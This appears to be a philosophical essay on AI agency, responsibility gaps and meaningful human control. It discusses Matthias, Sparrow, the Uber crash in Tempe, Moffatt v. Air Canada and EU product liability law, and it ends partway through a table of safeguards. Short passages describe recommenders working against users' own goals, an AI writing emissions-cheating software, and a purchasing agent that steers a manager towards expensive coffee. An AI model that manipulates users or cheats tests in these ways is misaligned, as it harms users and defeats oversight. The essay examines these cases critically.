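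The danger arises when a system is "adversarial" to its user. Crook defines this as behaving as if to maximise something that depends on the user acting against their own considered goals, whether or not anybody intended it. For example, someone might mean to be asleep by eleven but still be watching videos at one. Crook says the agential profile helps to explain a harm if four conditions hold:

1. The user suffers harm from acting against their considered goals while using the system.
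2. The system is adversarial to that user.
3. The harm would have been absent or milder if the system had lacked its agent-like abilities.
4. The harm would have been absent or milder if the user had recognised the system as an agent.

Many users report spending more time on such platforms than they would like, which is reasonable evidence for the first condition. For the third, Crook cites a study that linked recommender systems to excessive use of video sites. The second condition is less well supported. Platforms funded by advertising need users' attention, but they also gain viewing time when someone happily watches a film they had planned to see. A recommender may therefore be adversarial to one user and not to another.

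Crook acknowledges that the evidence for the fourth condition is only suggestive. Researchers have found that people respond differently to a system when its description changes, but this doesn't show that they would have stopped watching sooner. Many people know that their feed learns what holds their attention and keep scrolling anyway. Crook could answer that they know this only as a fact and don't react to the feed as the runner reacts to the dog. That is plausible, but it casts doubt on Crook's tentative proposal to notify users that a system is partly agential, since a notice might give them only the fact.

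Whether these users have failed to notice an agent depends on which account of agency one accepts. Dennett would probably count the recommender as an agent, but enactivists would not. Either way, the users have failed to notice a system that adjusts to their behaviour and keeps them watching.

An observer could make both errors about the same coffee order. The purchasing agent writes in full sentences and gives reasons, so the office manager treats the new brand as the agent's decision. The manager sees the shop's ranking software only as the order of products on a page. If the shop has trained that software to increase spending, and the purchasing agent takes the first item listed, the pressure towards expensive coffee comes from the ranking.

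### Noticing the errors

The experiments on impressions are evidence about people, not machines. The household robot did exactly the same things in both groups, so the difference in ratings must have come from the observers. This doesn't show that unpredictable systems lack goals, since a trainee buyer can be unpredictable and still have goals. Crook's argument is partly about the systems themselves, because what a recommender learns and how it affects viewing don't depend on whether anyone thinks of it as an agent.

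A manager should be suspicious of an impression of agency that began with a surprise. If nobody wondered what the purchasing agent wanted while it was buying cheap coffee, the switch in March may have increased the manager's curiosity more than it added evidence of agency. The impression is also suspect if the explanation feels satisfying but predicts nothing. The manager can check this by writing down what the supposed goal implies for next week's tea before the order arrives. The manager can also show a colleague the list of orders without the agent's messages. If the colleague sees no sign of a goal, the impression may have come from how the agent writes.

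Overlooked goal-seeking is more likely to show up in people's own results, when they keep ending up with something they had decided to avoid and somebody else profits from it. A stronger sign is that the system adjusts when they change their habits. Suppose the manager tells the purchasing agent to sort the shop's page by price, and the expensive coffee soon reappears as a suggestion at the checkout. A fixed page layout wouldn't do that, so the manager would have good reason to test the shop's software as well as the purchasing agent.

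## Assigning responsibility when the workings cannot be seen

Suppose the purchasing agent orders forty cases of the expensive coffee in one night, and the shop refuses to take them back. The manager had set a budget. The vendor's engineers never told the software to exceed it, and they can't find what led to the order. Each can say, perhaps truthfully, that they didn't want or foresee the loss. The firm may then face a responsibility gap, a harm for which someone seemingly ought to answer though nobody meets the usual conditions for answering.

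### From learning machines to the gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias starts with ordinary machines. An operating manual describes what a machine will do, and anyone who uses the machine as the manual describes accepts responsibility for the result. Common knowledge can serve as the manual. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles aren't supposed to explode. Responsibility goes with control, which the maker transfers to the user through the manual.

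Matthias argues that machines that learn upset this arrangement:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it. They must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. Some machines change their own rules while they work, in response to surroundings that their makers can't control.
3. Nobody can read what a neural network has learnt, so nobody can check it for errors except by trying it out.
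4. The maker therefore can't predict what the machine will do in a particular situation.
5. Often the operator can't supervise it either, because it works too fast or uses information that the operator lacks.
6. Society won't give up such machines, because simpler ones can't do the same work.
7. So some harms will occur over which nobody had enough control to be justly responsible.

In one example, a lift system learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money. The manufacturer points out that the lift has changed its own settings since it left the factory.

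The claim that nobody can read a neural network concerns opacity. The claim about supervision concerns operational autonomy, since it explains why people can't simply involve themselves more. Learning is separate from both, as Michie's matchbox machine shows: it learns even though its workings are visible and a person moves every bead.

None of the premises requires the machine to be an agent. Matthias says in a footnote that it is irrelevant whether artificial intelligence is real intelligence, because the gap "concerns the human part of the human–machine relationship". The article concludes that we must attribute some errors to the machine itself, but this doesn't make the machine an agent, any more than attributing a flood to a river makes the river one. The argument requires only that the errors not be attributable to the designer or the operator.

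The loss of control doesn't require much autonomy. Matthias describes a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, using radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. When the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody is responsible, and society bears the cost, as it does with other accidents. Matthias then imagines a vehicle that learns to judge terrain and falls into a hole while navigating by itself, and treats this as a new kind of problem. It isn't obvious why the second fall is more than another accident.

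### What has to be foreseeable

The weakest step is inferring a lack of responsibility from unpredictability. Matthias insists that errors are unavoidable when a machine learns by trial and error, so the manufacturer can predict that the lift will sometimes strand somebody, even though it can't predict that the lift will strand this executive on this day.

Matthias replies that statistics don't help here, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their optimum doesn't guarantee that any one of them will. Yet we often hold people responsible on the basis of statistics. A fireworks company that knows one rocket in a thousand flies sideways can't tell which one will, but it should still be held responsible for selling them without a warning. Matthias concedes in another footnote that the lift's maker might be responsible for failing to advertise the dangers, but calls this "a different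 point", even though it may be the main point for an injured person.

The same reasoning applies to the purchasing agent. Its weights don't change after release, so the vendor can test it on many trial purchases beforehand. Suppose one trial in 5,000 produces an absurdly large order, and nobody can explain why. If 1,000 firms then use the agent to make 1,000 purchases each, the vendor should expect about 200 such orders. The vendor would have difficulty claiming that these orders were unforeseeable, even though it couldn't predict which firms would be affected.

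Designers also sometimes choose which kinds of errors a system will tend to make. Matthias mentions a program for diagnosing lung cancer that its makers designed to miss very few cancers, even though this meant more false alarms. A healthy patient who is wrongly told they have cancer has been harmed by a deliberate trade-off, which the makers can defend and others can criticise. This leaves a much smaller responsibility gap than the one Matthias describes, limited to cases where the kind of harm was unforeseeable or where everyone took reasonable care and the harm happened anyway.

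### One gap, four gaps or none

The philosopher Robert Sparrow thinks that nobody can fairly be held responsible for what some machines do. His *Killer Robots* (2007) imagines an autonomous weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. He argues that the programmers are no more to blame than parents are for what their grown children do. The commanding officer, who sent the weapon but didn't choose the target, isn't to blame either. Blaming the weapon would achieve nothing, because nobody can punish it. Sparrow holds that a just war requires somebody to answer for the deaths it causes, and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

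Unlike Matthias, Sparrow relies on agency. He assumes that the weapons act for ends of their own, and without that assumption the comparison with grown children fails. An officer who releases an unpredictable weapon with no ends of its own is more like one who fires an inaccurate gun into a town, and we would blame the officer for that.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists" and argue that they have noticed only one gap out of four:

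| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom it is fair to blame | A road crash that no individual could have predicted or prevented |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | A doctor who can't tell a patient the reasons for a diagnosis |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain their decisions to citizens | A government that relies on a private company's software |
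| Active responsibility | People who know they have a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to do it | Managers who look only at a product's technical benefits |

Distinguishing the gaps is useful because different measures help with each. A program that displayed its reasons would help the doctor but wouldn't make the manager care about the product's effects. An insurance fund would pay the victims of the crash without explaining anything to them. The gap in public accountability may have little to do with machine learning. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's account of private contractors who could not or would not explain the failure of software that some American states used to allocate welfare benefits.

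They also point out that gaps in culpability are older than computers. In a large bureaucracy, so many people contribute to a decision that each may have a good excuse. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. They propose designing whole systems, including the people in them, for meaningful human control.

Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, see less of a problem. They observe that bridges sometimes collapse although nobody is to blame. We accept this if builders have made failure as rare as they feasibly can and kept the risk to each person low. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci answer that engineers know what reasonable care requires for a bridge, while people are arguing about what it requires for AI. This is a good reply, but standards become settled as courts and regulators decide cases.

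In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He sees responsibility as a flexible set of practices, such as demanding reasons and imposing sanctions, which people can adapt to new technology. After the coffee order, the manager can demand an explanation from the vendor, cancel the contract and restrict the software. This shows that people can nearly always do something, but Matthias could accept that and still say that nobody deserves blame.

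In *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps* (2022), Peter Königs is more cautious, asking those who believe in the gaps to say exactly when they occur and why they would be bad. If the firm gets its money back and the vendor fixes the software, the lack of a culprit may not matter. This seems right about coffee but is less convincing after a death, because the family may want more than money. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that people who can escape blame have less reason to be careful, and that the public, wanting somebody to blame, may settle on a scapegoat.

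### Volkswagen's software

Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, deny that a long technical chain leaves nobody responsible. Their main example is Volkswagen's emissions fraud. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that the company's diesel cars contained software that could detect an emissions test. The software turned on equipment that reduced emissions during a test and turned it off in normal driving, when emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit.

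Johnson and Verdicchio analyse the case as "triadic agency", in which a user delegates a goal to a designer, the designer creates an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact brings about the result. By "user" they mean whoever commissions the artefact, which here is Volkswagen's top management, not the drivers. The engineers were the designers, and the software was the artefact. The fraud needed all three, but only the people had intentions, so only they can be responsible for it.

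Managers said that the engineers had acted on their own. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that the managers had set the goals and created a culture in which engineers were afraid to admit failure. The dispute did not depend on the software learning anything. Once regulators found the software, its purpose was clear enough, but it was still hard to see who had intended what.

Johnson and Verdicchio then replace the engineers with an advanced AI. Managers tell it to make the car pass the test without making it more expensive, and it writes the same cheating software. Perhaps nobody intended a fraud. Johnson and Verdicchio trace the chain back to an earlier triad, in which managers commissioned the AI and human engineers built it, and ask whether either group had considered illegal solutions. If not, they may have been negligent. The example was futuristic in 2018, but programming agents now write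 software to meet stated goals every day.

They give two reasons for confining responsibility to humans. The first is that computation and intention are different kinds of thing, though they admit they have no decisive evidence for this. The second is that responsibility exists to motivate people, so it should fall on those who can prevent harm. The second reason is better, and it doesn't depend on the first. A fine changes how a vendor behaves whether or not its model has goals. But if some future software reliably became more careful when people held it responsible, the same reasoning would favour holding it responsible too.

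The triad also leaves out people who only operate the finished product. The office manager neither commissioned nor designed the purchasing agent, and the same is true of anyone whose employer tells them to supervise a machine.

### A boy and his wristband

Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, think the triad still separates people from machines too neatly. Their example condenses their observations from research on therapy for children. A boy, Noah, learns to wash his hands during the COVID-19 pandemic. Five years later he washes compulsively, his hands are inflamed, and he can't stop. His therapists offer him a wristband that measures his skin conductance and heart rate variability. When his stress rises, it gently signals him to use the techniques he has learnt in therapy.

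Noah's washing has become automatic, and the wristband meant to help him make conscious choices again may learn to adjust its own thresholds. Kropp and Renner call this co-agency, meaning that Noah, the wristband and the therapists produce the action together. They criticise Johnson and Verdicchio for overlooking how often humans behave automatically, and conclude that no single participant can bear the whole responsibility.

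Suppose the manufacturer has calibrated the wristband badly, which is a real danger because there is little comparative data for children. The wristband alerts Noah all day and makes him more anxious. The therapists can't check how it processes the data, the manufacturer has never met Noah, and his parents see only that he is getting worse. Co-agency describes well how this harm arises and why it could continue for weeks, but it is less helpful to parents who want to know where to complain.

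Kropp and Renner recognise that everyone in such a network may expect somebody else to take responsibility. Their seven guidelines include keeping the design open to revision, continually validating the calibration, and ensuring that patients and therapists can still decide without the device. They also say that people authorise the introduction of AI, and that the decisive moment is the organisation's decision to use it. This brings them closer to Johnson and Verdicchio than their criticism suggests. Many things may have contributed to Noah's anxiety, but identifiable people decided to give him the wristband, and a complaint can start with them.

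### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself. Rafaela Vasquez, whose job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency, sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash, and the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs it from the car's own data:

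| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | What it predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and unknown object | Stationary, or moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
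| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Could no longer steer round her, and held back from braking |
| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. As a result, it repeatedly treated Herzberg as something that had just appeared, although she was walking steadily across the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk.

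Uber was worried about false alarms, so it had also programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking. The car travelled about 19 metres in that second and did not alert Vasquez that the wait had begun. If hard braking could still prevent a collision after the wait, the car would brake hard. If not, it would only sound an alarm and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

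The car was a Volvo with its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and slowed the car to under 10 mph in the other three.

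A camera inside the car recorded Vasquez looking down towards the centre console for 34% of the time the car was moving. Her last long glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's status, but the tablet's data showed no interaction in the last 19 minutes. Her phone records showed that she was streaming a television programme. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

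The car's workings were hidden from Vasquez that night, but much less so from the investigators. It was enough for them to know that the system kept changing its classification of Herzberg, for instance from vehicle to unknown object, and that it was designed to discard her earlier positions each time. They didn't have to explain why the classification changed. Matthias is right that nobody can read a neural network like a list of rules, but several of the most important facts in Tempe were decisions that people had made about what to do with the network's output.

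### Who answered for the death

The NTSB, which doesn't assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency. Uber had cameras that could show whether operators were paying attention but rarely checked the recordings, and it had stopped putting a second employee in each car. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

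Prosecutors charged only one of these parties with a crime. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber before, so it passed the case to a neighbouring county. The attorney there, Sheila Polk (2019), wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for the company and gave no reasons. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had settled with Herzberg's family.

Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death*. Her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the television programme was playing on a different phone. They also argued that Uber should share the blame for leaving her alone in the car. The prosecutor replied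 that she had "one job and one job only", to watch the road.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) uses the case to illustrate a more general pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for an accident they had limited control over, which protects the technology's reputation. A clearer example is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly an aircraft they were used to monitoring. The stall warning stopped when the plane's angle became too extreme for the computer to accept, and started again whenever a pilot began to correct it. News reports concentrated on the pilots' mistakes.

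Elish doesn't think every accident with a machine produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave several patients massive overdoses. The public learnt of them only after months of inquiry, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. In Tempe, by contrast, the chief of police suggested within days that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator might face charges.

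The idea fits Vasquez only in part. The pilots had four confusing minutes and misleading warnings, while she had a clear duty and probably enough time, so she had some control over what she was blamed for. But people who supervise a machine that nearly always works typically become inattentive, and Uber was better placed than she was to know this and prepare for it. Johnson and Verdicchio's triad also leads to the people at Uber. Vasquez had neither commissioned nor designed the system, and those who had were never prosecuted. If the outcome was unfair, it was more because nobody else was convicted than because she was.

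### If the car had been an agent

On some accounts of agency, the car could arguably be called an agent. An observer could have predicted much of its driving by supposing that it wanted to finish its route without hitting anything. Its software even applied a crude version of the intentional stance to other road users, assigning a vehicle the goal of following its lane but assigning no goal to an unknown object.

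Accepting that the car was an agent wouldn't have changed any of the NTSB's findings. The software would still have discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, Uber would still have removed the second operator, and Vasquez would still have been looking down. The car's agency wouldn't have excused Vasquez either. If a driving instructor watches television while a learner drives into a pedestrian, the learner is an agent and may be partly to blame, but the instructor was there because the learner might make mistakes.

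Operational autonomy did affect the findings. The car had driven itself for 19 minutes without needing help, and experience like that makes people stop watching. Opacity mattered too, because Vasquez had no way of knowing that the car had detected an emergency and was waiting.

Whether the car had agency could affect the repair. If training had given it a persistent tendency to put a smooth ride before safety, removing the one-second wait would not have been enough, and engineers might have had to retrain it. Even then, identifying the tendency would mainly help Uber decide what to fix. Whether Uber should have found it before putting the car on a public road would depend on what tests the company had run and what it knew.

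### A chatbot's promise

Courts can often decide who must pay without deciding what a machine is. When Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. According to its reply, a passenger could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The airline's policy, on another page of the same website, didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied, but the airline refused.

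In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before a British Columbia small-claims tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, said. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and found the suggestion remarkable. It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

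The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which doesn't depend on how the chatbot worked. Moffatt had to show that the airline owed its customers a duty of care, that the statement was misleading, that the airline had failed to take reasonable care over it, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. The tribunal could decide the claim even though Air Canada told it nothing about the nature of the chatbot. It awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees.

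The airline's argument about agents would probably have failed even if the tribunal had accepted that the chatbot was an agent. In law, an agent is someone with authority to act for another, and companies are commonly liable for what their agents tell customers in the course of their work. A human clerk who gave Moffatt the same answer would have been an agent in both the legal and the philosophical sense, and the airline would still have had to pay.

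The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the case was easy because Air Canada knew its own policy and could have compared the chatbot's answers with it. The coffee order would be harder, because the firm and the vendor might disagree about how much testing was reasonable, and their contract might limit what the vendor has to pay.

### Product liability without opening the box

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive deals more directly with hidden workings. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to apply to products already on the market by then. Member states have until the same date to write the directive into national law. If a state misses that deadline, a victim generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

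The new directive treats software as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was at fault. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and courts must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale.

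Suppose a firm tells the purchasing agent to buy only biscuits without nuts, and it orders some that contain them. An employee with an allergy eats one and ends up in hospital. She sues the vendor, and the case might go as follows:

1. She shows the court the instruction, the order and her medical records. If these make her claim plausible, the court can order the vendor to disclose relevant evidence, such as its test results, while protecting its trade secrets.
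2. If the vendor refuses, the court presumes that the software was defective.
3. If the vendor complies but the evidence is too complex for her to prove her case without excessive difficulty, she has to show only that a defect, or its link to her illness, is likely. The court then presumes whichever of these she could not prove.
4. The vendor can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The directive's preamble lists having to explain the inner workings of an AI system as an example of such difficulty. So opacity can now help the victim's case, whereas in Matthias's view it stops us from holding the maker responsible. The court doesn't have to ask whether the software had a goal.

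These rules also limit the lift manufacturer's defence. A company normally escapes liability if the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product on the market, but not if the defect comes from software or updates that remain under its control. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to private property or data, and leaves purely financial losses to other law. It therefore would not help the stranded executive and would not have helped Moffatt, and the firm with forty cases of coffee would have to rely on its contract.

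The directive also does not identify anyone who deserves blame, so the gap in culpability remains. It does provide for victims to be compensated, which Königs might say is most of what matters, but a manufacturer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. Member states may restrict this defence under certain conditions, so whether a victim of such a defect receives compensation may depend on the country.

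## Keeping control without seeing the workings

Compensation comes after the harm, but the office manager also wants to stop the purchasing agent from ordering another forty cases of coffee, even though nobody can explain why it ordered the last forty. People control many things whose workings they don't understand. A rider can control a horse without knowing how its nervous system works, but the rider does know that the horse shies at plastic bags and how high it can jump. Control over opaque software may likewise depend more on knowing what it can do and how it tends to fail than on knowing how it works inside.

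### Tracking and tracing

"Meaningful human control" became a common demand in debates about autonomous weapons before anyone had worked out in detail what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, proposed two necessary conditions. They adapted Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions for guidance control, treating the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act:

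- **Tracking.** The system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing.** At least one person who designs or uses the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person is also in a position to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for it.

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose a television viewer sees Federer serving for the match against Nadal at Wimbledon, switches off, and concludes that Federer is this year's champion. In fact rain has stopped play and the BBC is showing last year's final, but Federer later wins this year's too. The viewer's belief is true and reasonable, but it isn't knowledge, because the viewer would have held it even if Federer had lost. Similarly, a targeting system tracks whether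 children are present only if it would report them when they were there and not when they weren't.

A good record doesn't prove that a system tracks the right thing. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learnt to tell wolves from huskies in photos and classified new photos correctly. It was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf photos, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

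A system can also track the wrong people's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow that a system may be under meaningful human control when it follows a designer's or lawmaker's reasons instead of its operator's, and that the people in control may have bad aims. If the vendor's instructions favour a partner's coffee, the purchasing agent may be under meaningful human control by the vendor. The definition leaves open the moral question of whose reasons are relevant.

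Tracing fails if one group knows a system's limits and another is responsible for its use. This leaves a responsibility gap even if everyone acts in good faith. In one military example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will answer for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The same could happen with coffee orders. The vendor's engineers may know that one order in 5,000 is absurdly large but assume that customers check, while the manager may accept responsibility for the budget but assume that the software doesn't make such mistakes.

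### What opacity takes away

A system can track reasons even if its workings are hidden. If the purchasing agent would respect a nut allergy, it would do so whether or not anyone could see inside it. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require that people be able to verify that the system responds to reasons, and opacity makes this harder. A single photo of a husky in the snow would have exposed the wolf program's reliance on snow, but someone had to think of testing for that. An engineer who could see what the program responded to would have known which photo to try.

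Tracing is easier to achieve in an opaque system. It requires someone to understand the system's capabilities and effects, which people can often learn from tests without understanding its weights or code. One such person is enough, so software that is opaque to the manager can still meet the condition if an engineer at the vendor understands what it does. Opacity prevents tracing only if nobody can say what the system might do. Whether anybody accepts responsibility depends more on training, contracts and job descriptions than on opacity.

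Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that people can sometimes keep control by changing a system's surroundings. A self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could still be under control on roads that give it a separate lane.

### Reliability in place of insight

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for Trust* that people can be justified in relying on a process they can't follow. They start from Humphreys's essential opacity, which they restate as meaning that it is impossible to access and check every step that supports a result. To answer sceptics who might conclude that nobody has good grounds for believing computer simulations, they propose computational reliabilism. It adapts the philosopher Alvin Goldman's view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Goldman compared such a process to a reliable espresso machine. A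 good cup from it makes another good cup likely, unlike one that an unreliable machine produced by luck.

Goldman didn't require people to show that the process was reliable. Durán and Formanek do, and they propose four sources of evidence:

- Programmers can verify that the software solves its equations correctly, and researchers can compare its results with measurements.
- Different models may agree. Two very different simulations of an epidemic in Italy agreed closely on its timing and differed by 5–10% on how many people it would affect.
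- The techniques used in the software have a history of successes and failures.
- Experts can judge the assumptions and say what range of results to expect. By itself, this is weaker evidence than verification.

These sources need justification in turn, and Durán and Formanek admit that they can't say where the chain ends. The manager can use some of the same kinds of evidence. The vendor's trial purchases test the product against reality, and if a rival product places similar orders from the same shopping list, there is some agreement between models. That agreement would be weak evidence if both models had learnt from much the same text.

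A high score may also measure the wrong thing. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) extends the account to machine learning and discusses a neural network that two computer scientists, Wu and Zhang, trained to sort about 1,850 ID photos into criminals and non-criminals. It scored 0.954 out of 1 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups. When Wu and Zhang assigned the labels at random, its accuracy fell to 48%, so the original result wasn't just memorisation. Durán still considers the network unreliable, because criminality is a social and legal category and high accuracy doesn't justify inferring it from someone's face. Likewise, if a vendor reports that 98% of the purchasing agent's orders match what staff usually buy, that figure measures how well the agent copies habits, not whether it would keep to a budget.

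Averages can also hide serious errors. Durán notes Humphreys's worry that such errors may be too rare to affect the statistics. An agent that gets one order in 5,000 wrong is right 99.98% of the time, even if the wrong order is the one for forty cases of coffee.

*Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* argues that people can't responsibly act on a computer's results without first assessing the system's reliability, since an error may have serious moral and legal consequences. Someone who has done this is well placed to meet the tracing condition, because they know what the system can do and what they are answering for.

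### Outside the tested range

Durán and Formanek say that a process that is reliable in one situation is very likely to be reliable in a similar one. But it is hard to know which situations are similar. To a person, a husky on grass and a husky on snow look much the same, but the wolf program would have put them in opposite classes. If people can't see what a system responds to, they can't be sure which changes will affect it.

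Suppose the purchasing agent has made 1,000 purchases without a serious error. If future purchases resemble these, the manager can be 95% confident that no more than about 3 in 1,000 will involve a serious error. Then the shop starts to sell coffee by the case instead of by the bag. The calculation no longer applies, because none of the 1,000 purchases shows whether the agent reads the unit or only the number. If it reads only the number, it will order ten cases when the office needs ten bags.

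Durán and Formanek warn that a method with a history of success may become unreliable in a completely different domain. That warning wouldn't help here, because buying coffee by the case doesn't seem like a different domain.

Seeing the workings doesn't remove the problem either. Uber's engineers could read their own rules, and the design still made no allowance for people who cross outside a crosswalk. But understanding the workings lets people predict some new cases in advance. Anyone who understands a simple heating timer knows it will be wrong by an hour when the clocks change. With the purchasing agent, somebody has to test the new case or keep the agent from meeting it. Tested reliability can therefore replace understanding while conditions stay within the tested range. Outside that range, control has to come from limits on what the system can do.

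### Judgement about opaque systems

In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) argue that trained human judgement can make up for some of what people can't see. Their examples are mostly military. They think an operator can get to know an opaque system as a handler knows an animal, by learning the signs that it is near its limits.

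Wood and Rebera say in a note that machines don't decide, choose or act, but only "execute processes". Later they describe humans and AI systems as "each kind of agent", which is hard to reconcile with the note. The inconsistency matters little, because their advice about control doesn't depend on whether machines have agency.

Autonomy makes opacity more dangerous. Suppose security staff use an opaque program to identify threats, and it flags an unarmed man. Nobody could have predicted the error, but a guard checks the video, sees no weapon and leaves the man alone. If the same program controls a weapon that attacks targets by itself, the error may kill him, and the weapon may be out of contact with anyone who could stop it. Its users may also have been unable to set suitable limits beforehand because they didn't know which mistakes were possible.

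This argument is sound, and it concerns only operational autonomy. Errors are hard to foresee in an opaque system, and if the system is also autonomous, there is no person who might catch them. This can happen even if the weapon has no goals of its own. But a person placed between the system's output and the action helps only if they can recognise the error. The guard could see that the man was unarmed, but a doctor who receives a diagnosis from an opaque system may have nothing to check it against.

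Wood and Rebera treat judgement as a limited resource. A commander may cope alone with one front but become overloaded when the enemy opens another. In their view, she shouldn't use an opaque system by default, but should consider one if she would otherwise run out of the judgement she needs for later decisions, and if simpler systems and other people can't help enough. They imagine a meter of remaining judgement that runs from 100 to 0. Someone who has delegated tasks should end the day near 0, because a higher reading would mean that person had delegated unnecessarily.

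That last claim is hard to accept, because a commander with no judgement left can't deal with a surprise attack that night. Tired people are also bad at noticing how tired they are. Wood and Rebera partly answer this by expecting superiors to take decisions away from subordinates who are unfit to make them. Their rule would be far too strict for buying coffee, but it is still worth asking what else the manager could do with the attention that 400 approvals a year take.

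Their confidence in human intuition is open to question. They argue that people's sensitivity to circumstances can't be written as rules, because if it could, somebody would probably have programmed it into machines. But machine-learning systems are opaque partly because nobody wrote their rules, so the lack of a written rule doesn't show that a machine can't do something. Intuition also takes time to develop, and the manager has to get to know a different system if the vendor replaces the model.

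Wood and Rebera think judgement requires some understanding of the system. To set sensible limits, a person needs at least a minimal grasp of how it works, what mistakes it might make and how severe they could be. They say anyone who lacks this shouldn't deploy the system.

### The imagined supervisor

Human supervisors see much of the situation through other machines. They get tired and bored, trust the screen over their own eyes, and lose skills they no longer practise. Some critics object that debates about human control instead assume a detached, rational supervisor who sees everything relevant and steps in whenever there is good reason. The political theorist Elke Schwarz argues that the technologies around the operator of an autonomous weapon can impair the operator's ability to make decisions. Critics also argue that when a decision comes from a person and a machine together, nobody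 can trace it to one individual.

This is a strong objection to proposals that only require a human "in the loop". It is less fair to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, who say that a human's presence isn't enough and want research into whether drivers are in practice able and motivated to do what designers expect of them. Tracing requires someone who could understand both what the system might do and that they would have to answer for it, and there can be such a person even when no one person caused the whole result.

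The objection does reveal a weakness in tracking. Suppose the purchasing agent offers the manager three coffees, listing the most expensive first with a paragraph recommending it. The manager chooses it, so the order follows the manager's reasons, but the agent helped to produce those reasons. A system could therefore appear to track what people want partly by changing what they want. The choice would be better evidence of control if the manager had made it from the shop's plain price list.

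### Four safeguards for the purchasing agent

The manager can use all of these safeguards without seeing the agent's workings:

| Safeguard | Does it depend on autonomy? | Does it depend on agency? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending limit | No | No | Permits any bad order below the limit |
| Reversible orders | Yes, because someone has to notice in time | No | The return period may end first |
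| Prior approval | Yes, because it works by reducing autonomy | Partly, if the agent supplies the information | Can become a formality |
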